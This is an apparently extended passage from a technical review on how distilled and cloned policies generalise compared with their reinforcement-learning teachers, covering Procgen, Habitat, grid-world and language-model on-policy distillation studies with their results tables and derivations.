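Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on only ten levels of each game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then trained a randomly initialised network to match each agent's action probabilities in situations stored from the agent's own play. This network received no rewards and was trained on no other levels.

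On new levels, the students did significantly better than their teachers in five games: BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. CoinRun was not one of them. Lyle and colleagues also found that the gap between scores on training levels and on new ones was consistently no larger for the students than for their teachers. But this gap can shrink because a student plays the training levels worse, so the higher scores in the five games are stronger evidence. The researchers had expected a benefit only where the new levels were similar enough to the training levels, and they think the differences between games depend heavily on how each game generates its levels.

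Researchers tested students of deep Q-networks on four Atari games. One student learned all the teacher's action values, and the other learned to predict the teacher's actions. The researchers checked whether each network still chose the same action after they added random noise to the screen, and whether it responded to a blend of two screens with an action it would have taken on one of them. Both students were steadier than the teacher. The student trained to predict actions was the most robust to noise, and it matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

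Robustness to noise is useful when the change to the screen doesn't matter. But moving the coin in CoinRun also changes only a small part of the screen, and a policy that seeks the coin should then act differently. Robustness to noise therefore can't show whether a student responds to the things its goal depends on.

### Why a copy can generalise better than the original

Lyle and colleagues attribute the teachers' weakness to how the teachers learn. Most reinforcement-learning agents use temporal-difference learning, in which the training target for one situation includes the network's current estimate for the next. These estimates are poor at first, and their errors follow a particular pattern.

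Take a row of ten squares with a coin on the last one. Taking the coin earns 1 point, and each extra step before it multiplies the value by 0.9. An agent that walks towards the coin starts with every estimate at zero, and on each pass it updates every square from the square after it:

| | Square 5 | Square 6 | Square 7 | Square 8 | Square 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
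| After two passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| After three passes | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Correct values | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The correct values form a gentle slope, so a network that gives similar squares similar values would be right. But the first target is a spike, with square 9 worth 1 and square 8, which looks almost the same, worth nothing. The network can fit this only by treating similar situations as unrelated. The slope doesn't reach square 1 until the ninth pass.

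Lyle and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that keep a table of values. They break the value function down into patterns, each with a number $\lambda_i$ that measures its smoothness. The number is 1 for a pattern that is constant across situations, and −1 for one that flips its sign at every step. If $\alpha_i^t$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in the estimates at time $t$, and $\alpha_i^\pi$ is the correct amount, then

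$$\alpha_i^t - \alpha_i^{\pi} = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\,(\alpha_i^0 - \alpha_i^{\pi}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error in the constant pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and the error in the flipping pattern at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. An agent that learned from the full returns of finished episodes would correct all the patterns at the same speed.

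To look for the damage in real networks, Lyle and colleagues trained a network a little further on one situation and measured how its estimates changed in the others. In a lookup table, only the entry for that situation would change. Agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards came to behave much like lookup tables and generalised less between situations than networks with random parameters, but agents trained without any reward did not. In Procgen, critics with their own network showed the same tendency early in training. The PPO teachers used one network for both the policy and the critic, so the critic's training could also affect the policy. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), describes a related problem called capacity loss, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new targets during reinforcement learning.

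A student avoids all this because it starts with a fresh network and learns from the teacher's final, fixed policy. But the experiments don't isolate the cause, because the student differs from its teacher in starting parameters, targets and loss all at once. Weltevrede and colleagues object that the theory shows how temporal-difference learning does harm, and so explains the benefit of distillation only indirectly.

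### Covering more situations and averaging students

Weltevrede and colleagues look for a more direct explanation of why distilled students generalise. They consider tasks with a symmetry, such as a two-jointed robot arm that has to move its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder can be anywhere on the circle, and the right movement is the same from every position. Training covers only a few of the positions used in the test, which includes all of them.

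If the teacher is optimal in the training positions, the return that the student loses in new positions has an upper limit:

$$J^{\pi^*} - J^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

Here $J^{\pi^*}$ is the best possible return in the new positions, $J^{\hat\pi}$ is the student's return, and $N$ is the number of students whose outputs the engineer averages. The constants $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the task, the network design and the data. $\kappa$ measures how far a new position can be from the nearest training position. For rotations, it is the distance that a point one unit from the centre moves in the largest turn needed to reach a new position from the nearest training position. With two training positions on opposite sides, that turn is 90 degrees and $\kappa$ is 1.41. With four positions $\kappa$ is 0.77, and with eight it is 0.39.

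The theorem holds even if the teacher is arbitrarily bad outside the training positions. Whatever the student does well in new positions, then, it need not have got from a teacher that could do the same. The proof also assumes infinitely wide networks and a smoothly changing environment, so Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea with ordinary networks. All the students earned about 1.17 in the training positions. Their returns in the new ones were:

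| Training positions | Number of students averaged | Return in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |

Doubling the number of positions from four to eight helped more than averaging a hundred students. Averaging reduces errors that differ between students, but not errors they share. If single students are typically off by 0.3 in independent directions, the average of ten is off by about 0.1. But if "go right" is easier for nearly every network to learn than "get the coin", the average of a hundred students will still go right.

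An engineer can also improve coverage without new levels. In a version of the task where the arm's starting pose varied as well, a student trained on the teacher's normal episodes earned 0.39 in new situations. Adding episodes that started from random poses in the same four positions raised this to 0.49.

Weltevrede and colleagues then tried Four Rooms, a grid world with no such symmetry. They trained the teacher with PPO, but an exploring agent that ignored reward moved it to a different position at the start of each episode. The teacher scored 0.92 on training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. They distilled it on three datasets: its normal episodes, its episodes after the explorer had moved it, and an even mixture of its normal episodes and the explorer's own movements. Students trained on either of the last two did significantly better than those trained on normal episodes, and averaging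 ten students helped every time. One group of ten scored 0.84 on new layouts. Ten students trained on the episodes that started from explored positions generalised significantly better than the teacher. This took extra steps equal to about 12% of those the teacher had needed.

The mixture harmed behaviour cloning because half of the recorded actions came from the explorer, which earns no reward. A student that learns the teacher's action probabilities can learn from the situations the explorer reached without copying its actions. The teacher had started many training episodes in similar situations, so its probabilities there could reflect skills that never appear in its normal play.

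### Clones that fall behind

The second Procgen study is less encouraging. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 games, cloned them from a million recorded steps of their expert play, and tested the clones on new levels. On average over the games, the clones scored lower than the PPO agents on both the new levels and the training levels.

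Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results. Mediratta and colleagues' clones learned from recorded actions, while Lyle and colleagues' students learned from the teacher's full action probabilities. A teacher trained on ten levels has probably memorised more than one trained on 200, which leaves its student more room to improve on it. And a clone that plays the training levels worse than its teacher hasn't fully learned the policy, so some of its shortfall on new levels may come from poor copying rather than a particular weakness in new situations. Mediratta and colleagues note that methods in this setting typically underfit their training levels. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

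Mediratta and colleagues increased the number of levels in the recordings from 200 to as many as 100,000, and the clones' scores on new levels improved significantly. Recording more steps from the same levels didn't produce such an improvement. This fits Weltevrede and colleagues' results, since the extra steps do little to make the training data more like the new levels.

On new levels, the clones also beat several offline reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from the same fixed recordings but use the rewards in them. This held even when half the recordings came from an agent that was only 50% as good as the expert. When the researchers trained and tested on the same single level with recordings of mixed quality, offline reinforcement learning did as well as cloning or better. Reward information therefore doesn't automatically help a policy in new situations, though in the robot-grasping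 experiments described earlier, a critic helped with new objects more than imitating successful episodes did.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, suggest one reason why offline methods generalise poorly. These methods lower the estimated values of actions missing from the recordings, because an agent that overestimated them might keep choosing them. If the recordings cover some levels better than others, the methods lower the values unevenly.

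Weltevrede and colleagues studied the effect of errors in the teacher's values by distilling networks from values they had lowered themselves, using the arm with four training positions. Suppose the best movement is worth 1.0 and the next best 0.8. Lowering the second value to −9.2 in all four positions creates a large but even error. Lowering it by different, smaller amounts in each position creates an uneven error, which gives the student a difference between the positions that doesn't exist. They prove that a student can still act optimally in new positions after an arbitrarily large even error, if the best movement stays far enough ahead of the others, while in certain tasks a much smaller uneven error guarantees a bad result. In their experiment, students trained on even errors stayed close to the best possible return once the error was large enough, even when it was ten times the maximum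 return. Students trained on uneven errors never did better than these, and they got worse as the errors grew.

The same reasoning suggests that a teacher's accidental habits could mislead a student if those habits differ between similar levels, but the experiment tested only errors in values.

### New destinations in familiar buildings

A new Procgen level usually changes both the scenery and the route. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025), a single-author preprint, separates these two changes in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. The agent sees through a camera and is given the target's position relative to its own. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target.

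Song compared a PPO agent, which learned from its own attempts, with a clone of a shortest-path planner. The planner was a search program, not a trained agent. The two networks had the same design, except that the clone had no critic. Both trained on 2,000 pairs of start and target in each of four indoor scenes. Song tested them on some of those pairs, on new pairs in the same scenes, and on 994 pairs in 14 new scenes.

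The first measure was how often the agent reached the target. The second, success weighted by path length (SPL), also penalises detours. An agent that reaches the target in 12.5 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.8 for that episode, and a failure scores zero.

On trained pairs, the clone scored about 96% on both success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length), and its SPL was 13% better than the PPO agent's. On new pairs in familiar scenes, the PPO agent reached the target 96.75% of the time, and the clone did worse than the PPO agent on both measures. The clone also did worse in new scenes, but by a smaller margin.

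Song then gave the clone the planner's routes for another 2,000 pairs in each scene. This nearly closed the gap in SPL, in both familiar and new scenes, but the clone still reached its target much less often than the PPO agent did. The clone's SPL equaled its success rate, so it took the shortest route whenever it arrived, while the PPO agent sometimes took a longer one. The clone seems to have learned to produce routes like the planner's, and to have had no other way of reaching the target when it couldn't.

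The comparison favoured the PPO agent in some respects. It learned from its own attempts, including its mistakes, whereas the planner made no mistakes, so the clone never saw how to recover from one. The PPO agent's reward also depended on whether each step brought it closer to the target along a walkable route, which takes a map to work out. Without this part of the reward, it failed completely. Song predicts that the gap in success rate would remain even with infinitely many optimal routes, but tested only one increase in the number of routes.

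### Joining pieces of old routes

Song attributes the PPO agent's advantage to stitching, which means joining parts of past trajectories into a route the agent has never taken as a whole.

Suppose two roads leave a town square. The east road reaches a crossroads after three moves and a bakery after two more. The west road ends at a library after four moves. A museum stands just behind the library, but a wall separates them, and the only way to the museum is from the crossroads, in four moves. The record contains three trips: from the square to the bakery, from the square to the library, and from the station to the museum through the crossroads. Now someone has to get from the square to the museum.

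A clone has no example of this trip, so its behavior depends on which recorded trip the new one resembles. The museum is next to the library, and the recorded way to the library is west, so the clone will probably go west and get stuck at the wall.

A temporal-difference learner can work out the answer from the same three trips. Suppose each move earns a reward of −1 and every estimate starts at −20. In the station trip, the crossroads is four moves from the museum, so the crossroads gets a value of −4. The bakery trip goes from the town square to the crossroads in three moves, so the squares before the crossroads get −5, −6 and −7, counting back to the town square. No recorded move connects the library to the museum, so the estimate for the west road never rises. The agent goes east, following the first half of the bakery trip and then the second half of the station trip.

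The learner needs to use the moves from the bakery trip to learn about the museum, which is possible because every step loses one point, whatever the destination. An agent that learns by trial and error also gets many trips to join, because its attempts to reach one target often end somewhere else.

However, Song did not test stitching directly. The example relies on learning from the next square's estimate. According to the preprint's formulas, the PPO agent learned from the rewards that followed in the same episode and used its critic only as a baseline. The explanation therefore may not fit this agent. The agent's experience of recovering from mistakes could account for much of the difference.

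Stitching also happens during training. If the east road closes afterwards, an agent with frozen parameters will still head east, because it made its estimates when the road was open. It has learned to reach more destinations from more places, but not to find a new route when the old one fails. A student can learn the joined routes too, if an engineer records the teacher taking them.

### Demonstrators that have to search

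A shortest-path planner has the whole route before it starts, but its clone has to act on camera images. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) found in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* that clones do better on new tasks when the demonstrator has less information about the task being demonstrated. Their demonstrators were people, not trained agents.

In two Procgen games, Maze and Heist, some people could see the whole level and others could see only the area around their character. All the recordings showed the whole level, so only the players' behaviour differed. Players with the limited view had to explore, so they took about 52 steps to finish a maze, compared with about 29 for the others. Clones of both groups came close to the maximum score on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the scores of clones trained on players who saw everything fell slightly as training went on,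 while the scores of the other clones kept rising. In Maze, the researchers also gave a clone enough extra recordings of players who saw everything to match the total number of steps in the other group's recordings, and it still overfitted.

Zisselman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a robot arm that puts pegs into holes. The clones trained on a square and a star, and the researchers tested them on a plus sign and an ellipse as well. In these tests, the people controlling the arm saw the hole clearly, saw it through random noise, or saw an image in which software had hidden its shape. The success rates were:

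| What the demonstrators saw | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Shape of the hole hidden | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

People who could see the hole lined up the peg and pushed it in. Those who couldn't see it had to search by feel, so their recordings included how to find the right angle for a hole of unknown shape. Under heavy noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, which made their clones perform worse.

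Zisselman and colleagues also derive a limit on how much reward a clone loses across new tasks. One term of the limit grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on knowing which task it is. Halving $I$ reduces this term as much as doubling $m$. Clones of reinforcement-learning agents could benefit if their teachers learned with a restricted view of the task, but the experiments don't cover that case. The clones also need memory, because what to try next depends on what they have already tried.

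### Skill or goals?

Most of these tests measure skill rather than goals. The Procgen levels change, but the reward stays tied to the same things. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so a clone that only runs to the right can still score well. A student that beats its teacher on these levels might have learned to dodge unfamiliar obstacles better, whether or not it has the same goal.

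Lyle and colleagues' results bear on inheritance in one respect, since a student that does better than its teacher in new situations has generalized the teacher's behavior in its own way. If it can do this with jumping and dodging, it can probably do it with goals too. Running the two-teacher experiment in CoinRun with the coin moved would show how much the teacher still influences the student's goals.

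Song's experiment comes closer to testing for a goal because the target changes from one episode to the next. With the extra routes, the clone nearly matched the PPO agent's SPL on new pairs, so it was clearly responding to the target and not just repeating routes it knew. But it received the target's direction and distance as input at every step, and it learned how to use them from the planner's routes. The result shows that the clone can follow an instruction, as Gato and RoboCat did with some of their prompts and goal images. Song could have tested whether the clone would switch to another route by closing a door on the shortest one after it set off.

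The robot with the pegs tries something else when its first attempt fails, which is part of what goal pursuit requires, but a habit of turning the peg until it drops would produce the same behaviour. One could test for such a habit by giving the robot a hole too small for the peg, with one of the right size beside it. A clone with only the habit would keep turning the peg over the first hole, while one trying to get the peg in might eventually move to the second.

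## What changes when the teacher scores the student's own actions?

An engineer who has the teacher network can use student-driven training, in which the student plays its own games and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities in every situation it reaches, such as the middle squares of the five-by-five board. Teacher-driven training uses situations from the teacher's games instead.

Student-driven training can pass on behaviour that the teacher has learned but no longer shows. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that a student's own mistakes, especially early on, take it to many situations that a nearly deterministic teacher would not visit.

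### Students in random grid worlds

Czarnecki and colleagues generated 1,000 grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with randomly placed walls, rewards and exits. They trained a teacher in each world, then trained students on the teacher's games, on the students' own games, or on games of random moves. Students trained on their own games reached the teacher's full return in about a third as many steps as those trained on the teacher's games, and about a tenth as many as those trained on random games.

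Teacher-driven training did better only at matching the teacher along the teacher's own trajectories. Over the whole board, training on the random games eventually gave the closest match, but it would work poorly in a large environment, where random moves rarely lead anywhere useful. The advantage of student-driven training also shrank as the teacher's moves became more random, since a more random teacher covers more of the board itself.

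These students stored separate probabilities for each observation, so they could not generalise from one square to a similar one. The experiment therefore shows that covering more situations in training helps, but not how a neural network would behave in situations that training did not cover.

Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, compared the methods with neural networks on Atari games, simulated bodies and four Procgen games, including CoinRun. He also tested a student-driven method that added the game's reward. On new Procgen levels, the students' scores as a share of their teachers' were:

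| Size of student network | Teacher-driven | Student-driven | Student-driven with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the teacher | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Same size | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Larger | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

Student-driven training scored slightly higher at every size, but the confidence intervals for the two reward-free methods overlapped. Adding the reward made more difference than whether the teacher or the student played the games.

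Extra coverage doesn't necessarily determine which goal the student learns. In the seven-cell corridor, with the coin in cell 7, the teacher's record contains three situations. A wandering student can reach six, with the agent anywhere from cell 1 to cell 6. A right-moving teacher and a coin-seeking teacher would both go right in all six. The student's moves can change its own position but not the coin's, so its training still can't distinguish the two goals. The engineer could move the coin and ask for the teacher's probabilities there too, but then the student would train on the situation meant to test what it had inherited.

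### Updates that never settle

Student-driven training has a mathematical weakness. The usual update makes the student more like its teacher in the situations the student has just visited, but ignores that changing the student's actions also changes which situations it will visit next. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in general, such updates don't follow the gradient of any loss function, so there is no single quantity that must keep falling during training.

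This does no harm in simple cases. If the student stores separate probabilities for each situation and always gives every action some chance, it still converges to the teacher's policy. But when the update also includes the game's reward, the student can go round in circles forever. Czarnecki and colleagues give an example with two rooms:

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | costs 1 point | costs 2 points |
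| Right room | free | costs 3 points |

The student chooses a room and then a door. It can't tell the rooms apart, so it chooses the left door with the same probability in both. The teacher can tell them apart and takes the right door in the right room. The imitation term pushes the student towards that door only when the student is in the right room.

When the student usually takes the left door, the right room has the lower loss, so the student starts going there more often. In that room, the imitation term pushes it towards the right door, and this push outweighs the reward once the student visits the room more than half the time. But when the student usually takes the right door, the right room has the higher loss, so the student returns to the left room. The imitation term has no effect there, so the reward moves the student back to the left door and the cycle repeats.

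Czarnecki and colleagues fix this by also penalizing the student for how much it will disagree with the teacher in the next situation. The update then follows a proper loss because it accounts for where the student's actions lead. In the two-room game, the corrected student settles on the right room and the right door. The imitation term values its agreement with the teacher there at up to four points, while the student loses three points for the door. The student can now increase its agreement with the teacher by choosing where to go, which can conflict with earning the game's reward.

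Researchers may rarely notice the cycling, because they often stop training early or shrink the updates over time. Fading out the imitation term also avoids the conflict.

### Kickstarting

Schmitt and colleagues use a fading imitation term in kickstarting. The student plays its own games and minimises

$$L_k = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

$L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the student collects more reward. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence from teacher to student plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. The weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much imitation matters at training step $k$. Schmitt and colleagues let it fall towards zero, so that the student relies on its teacher at first and on the reward later.

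They tested this on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, which also supplied some of Gato's data. They scored each task so that human performance is 100, capped higher scores at 100, and averaged the results. After 10 billion frames of training, the scores were:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Small teacher | 39.7 |
| Large network trained from scratch | 51.9 |
| Large student, imitation weight fixed at 1 | 41.2 |
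| Large student, weight adjusted automatically | 56.9 |
| Large student, weight falling to zero over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Large student with a specialist teacher for each task | 73.8 |

The student with the automatically adjusted weight beat its teacher by 43%. Much of this advantage came from its larger network, which scored 51.9 without a teacher. With specialist teachers, the student reached a score of 50 in about a tenth of the frames that a network trained from scratch needed.

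These results can't show what imitation alone passes on, because the student was rewarded for the same outcomes as its teacher and could have learned to pursue them without inheriting anything. In the run with the automatically adjusted imitation weight, imitation had almost no influence after 2 billion frames, which left 8 billion frames of ordinary reinforcement learning. The student whose imitation weight stayed at 1 ended close to its teacher's score, but it also received the reward. Schmitt and colleagues also trained a student on several teachers without any reward, and it fell increasingly far behind the kickstarted students.

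In a maze task, the agent repeatedly restarts at a random position while the layout and the goal stay the same, so it needs to remember the maze. The network trained from scratch never learned to do this, but a specialist teacher did, and so did the student kickstarted from it. The imitation term constrained only the student's moves, not its memory. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the student learned to remember because it could not otherwise predict the teacher's moves after a restart. This supports the argument from prediction, though only for memory. The student was also rewarded for reaching the goal, so imitation may not fully explain the result.

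Spigler tested more directly what happens without a reward by adding random noise to the parameters of teachers for four Atari games, which cut their scores to 34% of the original. Students that learned only by imitation reached 40% with teacher-driven training and 46% with student-driven training, while students that also received the reward reached 64%. In four Procgen games, the damaged teachers and both kinds of reward-free student all scored between 63% and 65%. Without the reward, the students had little information about which of the teacher's moves were mistakes.

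### On-policy distillation of language models

Language-model developers use a form of student-driven training called on-policy distillation. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in that answer given the text before it. Training then makes the student more likely to write tokens to which the teacher gave high probability.

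Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that developers have adopted on-policy distillation for training large models. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the method is attractive because the student learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a signal for every token, as in supervised training. Reinforcement learning often gives only one reward for a whole answer.

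The method usually minimises the KL divergence from student to teacher. For the text so far, $h$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_a \pi_S(a \mid h)\,\big[\ln \pi_S(a \mid h) - \ln \pi_T(a \mid h)\big].$$

Define a reward for each token as the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's:

$$r(h,a) = \ln \pi_T(a \mid h) - \ln \pi_S(a \mid h).$$

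The divergence is then minus the average reward of the tokens that the student writes, so minimising one maximises the other. To see what the training update does, we differentiate the divergence with respect to the student's parameters $\theta$. The term that comes from the student's logarithm inside the bracket is $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_S(a \mid h)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is

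$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}\big[\,r(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_S(a \mid h)\,\big].$$

This is the update used by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to its reward. Cui and colleagues and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) both describe on-policy distillation this way.

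In the starting corner of the five-by-five board, for example, the teacher goes up with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while the student gives each move 0.5. The student's reward is $\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or 0.34, for going up, and $\ln(0.3/0.5)$, or −0.51, for going right. The average reward is −0.09, and the divergence is 0.09. When the student matches the teacher, every reward is zero, and zero is the highest possible average.

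Without the term for the student's own probability, going up would earn the higher reward however often the student did it, so the student would learn to go up every time. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for the cross-entropy in that direction. Subtracting the logarithm of the student's probability preserves both routes if the student can match the teacher exactly. In practice it often can't. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that the method reduces the variety of the student's text and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain.

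The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* relates the combinations to older methods:

| Text written by | Teacher-to-student KL | Student-to-teacher KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | supervised fine-tuning | offline reinforcement learning |
| Student | DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations a learner reaches | on-policy distillation |

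On-policy distillation trains the student on an outcome, which is writing text that the teacher rates as probable. We can call this the teacher's approval, and it differs from the teacher's own goal. A teacher trained to solve maths problems may have been rewarded for each correct answer, but the student's reward doesn't depend on whether its answer is correct. The student may also lose behaviour that it would have kept if it had trained without the teacher. For example, a student exploring by itself might discover the shortcut of pressing the hidden fifth button on the board. But if the student gives the button a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the student's reward for pressing it is −4.6, so it learns to stop.

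Training on the teacher's approval doesn't guarantee that the student pursues approval, just as rewarding agents for collecting coins didn't make them seek coins. As long as the teacher rates correct answers highly, a student that achieves either approval or correctness achieves both. When the teacher rates bad text highly, a student can win approval without being correct.

### High ratings for bad text

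Cui and colleagues compared a successful case of distillation with a failed one. In the successful case, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the student's starting model trained further with reinforcement learning on maths. The student's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

The failure involved a Qwen3-4B teacher and a smaller student that had not been trained to follow instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. After training, 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's answers.

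Before training the student, Cui and colleagues ranked its answers by the average reward that the teacher's probabilities gave them. With JustRL-1.5B, the highest-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct than the lower-ranked ones. With Qwen3-4B, they were longer, more repetitive and almost all wrong. Training then made the highly ranked behaviour more common. The student had not copied the repetition from its teacher, which hardly ever repeated itself.

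*Mismatch Matters* (2026) suggests how a teacher can give high ratings to text it would not write on its own. When the teacher continued student answers in which at least 30% of the tokens belonged to repetitive passages, it kept up the repetition in 93% of cases. The teacher rarely starts a loop, but once the student has started one, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation, so the student gets a good rating for carrying on.

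Averaging the rewards over an answer can make this worse. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning earn an average reward of −0.4. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler that earn zero, the average rises to −0.04, although the reasoning is no better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem and the opposite one, in which a student learns to write only a very short, safe opening that the teacher rates highly. In a case study from *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher gave high probabilities to filler words, loops and garbled text after the student had reached a valid answer.

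A student can collapse for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preferences. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) attributes some of the growth in length to the two models using different tokens to mark the end of a text. The teacher gives the student's end marker a low probability, so training makes the student less likely to stop. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that growing length and repetition also occur in a student as large as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

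A student can also develop a habit that its teacher doesn't have. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a student model learned to write formal specifications for programs. On problems where the teacher never used a particular form of specification, the student used it in 54.6% of its samples, even though that form often failed to compile. Someone who compared only the finished student's behaviour with its teacher's might wrongly conclude that the habit had nothing to do with distillation.

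On-policy distillation mostly strengthens what the student already does. Cui and colleagues gave the students in their successful runs 256 attempts at each AIME problem. The trained students solved problems more reliably. But after giving the untrained students up to 1,024 attempts and checking the solutions by hand, the researchers found no problem that only a trained student could solve. Their method scores only the tokens that the student samples, so it doesn't directly encourage a behaviour the student never tries. A clone trained on the teacher's text would be exposed to such behaviour. These experiments used small models and only maths problems, so this limit may not hold elsewhere.

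In the failed case, two simple changes raised average accuracy over four sets of competition problems from 10.2%. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from training gave 13.2%, and starting from a student that had first learned from worked solutions gave 16.4%. Both changes affected only which of the student's actions the teacher's scores could reinforce, not the teacher itself.

### A teacher that lets the student delay

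A teacher can also score actions too highly when each is reasonable alone but together they waste time. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, studied language-model agents in three text environments (household tasks, online shopping and science experiments) with a limited number of turns per task.

Zhao and Yu looked for turns where the untrained student's wording differed most from what the teacher would write, then had the teacher take over from those points. In science tasks, the teacher succeeded in 27.5% of attempts, compared with 18.6% for the student from the same points. The figures were 10.2% and 6.1% for shopping, and 44.2% and 39.9% for household tasks. The teacher's success rates were not high, but the student's mistakes had not put the tasks beyond the teacher's ability.

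Even so, the teacher gave fairly high probabilities to the student's hesitation and repeated searching. When Zhao and Yu added one of the teacher's successful takeovers to its input, its probability for the student's hedging words fell by 8% to 13%, two to three times the drop for most of the student's other words. They argue that one more search looks sensible when the teacher rates each token without information about how the episode will end.

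They therefore trained a copy of the teacher to give those better-informed ratings without seeing a takeover, and used this repaired teacher to train new students. The share of episodes that ran out of turns was:

| Agent | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 39.8% | 56.7% | 35.7% |
| Untrained student | 55.0% | 56.7% | 38.6% |
| Student of the original teacher | 34.3% | 55.9% | 31.9% |
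| Student of the repaired teacher | 19.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% |

The student's success rate on household tasks rose from 65.8% with the original teacher, which scored 63.1%, to 81.9% with the repaired one. The method also worked when the teacher was a copy of the untrained student, so the improvement didn't depend on a more knowledgeable model.

The ordinary students ran out of turns nearly as often as their teachers, so these results don't show that they failed to imitate. A teacher acts by drawing tokens from the same probabilities it uses to rate the student, so a student that matched those probabilities everywhere would run out of turns just as often. The repaired ratings contained extra information because Zhao and Yu chose the successful takeovers using a majority vote or another language model as a judge. This selection didn't need the task's reward, but it still favoured finished tasks,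 much as Gato's filter favoured successful episodes.

*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each of the teacher's suggested actions by its effect on the student's own expected reward. If an action works for the teacher but makes the student more likely to fail, the student learns to avoid it. This addresses Ross and Bagnell's example of a narrow road that only a skilled driver should take. As with kickstarting, though, the student learns about the outcome from the task's reward, so its success can't show what it inherited from the teacher.

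### Teachers that make random mistakes

Theory gives another reason to prefer the student's own situations. Foster and colleagues had shown that the number of recorded episodes a clone needs doesn't have to grow with their length. Adam Block, who worked on that proof, is also among the researchers who found an important exception. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a teacher that follows a good policy $\pi^*$ most of the time but makes random mistakes:

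$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

At each step, the teacher uses the noise policy $\nu$ with probability $\eta$. The student has access only to this noisy teacher but is meant to perform as well as the good policy.

If the teacher makes a mistake on 5% of steps, only about one recorded episode in 170 goes 100 steps without a mistake, and about one in 28,500 goes 200. A clone may therefore have almost no useful examples of what the good policy does at the end of a long task, because earlier mistakes have led most recordings into other situations. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the student knows exactly how the noise in the teacher's actions works.

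With student-driven training, the teacher's mistakes affect its feedback but not where the student goes next. The student can reach step 100 by itself and get feedback there, 95% of which still comes from the good policy. The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task. If the good policy is deterministic and the noise is spread thinly over many actions, the number need not grow with length at all, even when the noise distribution is unknown.

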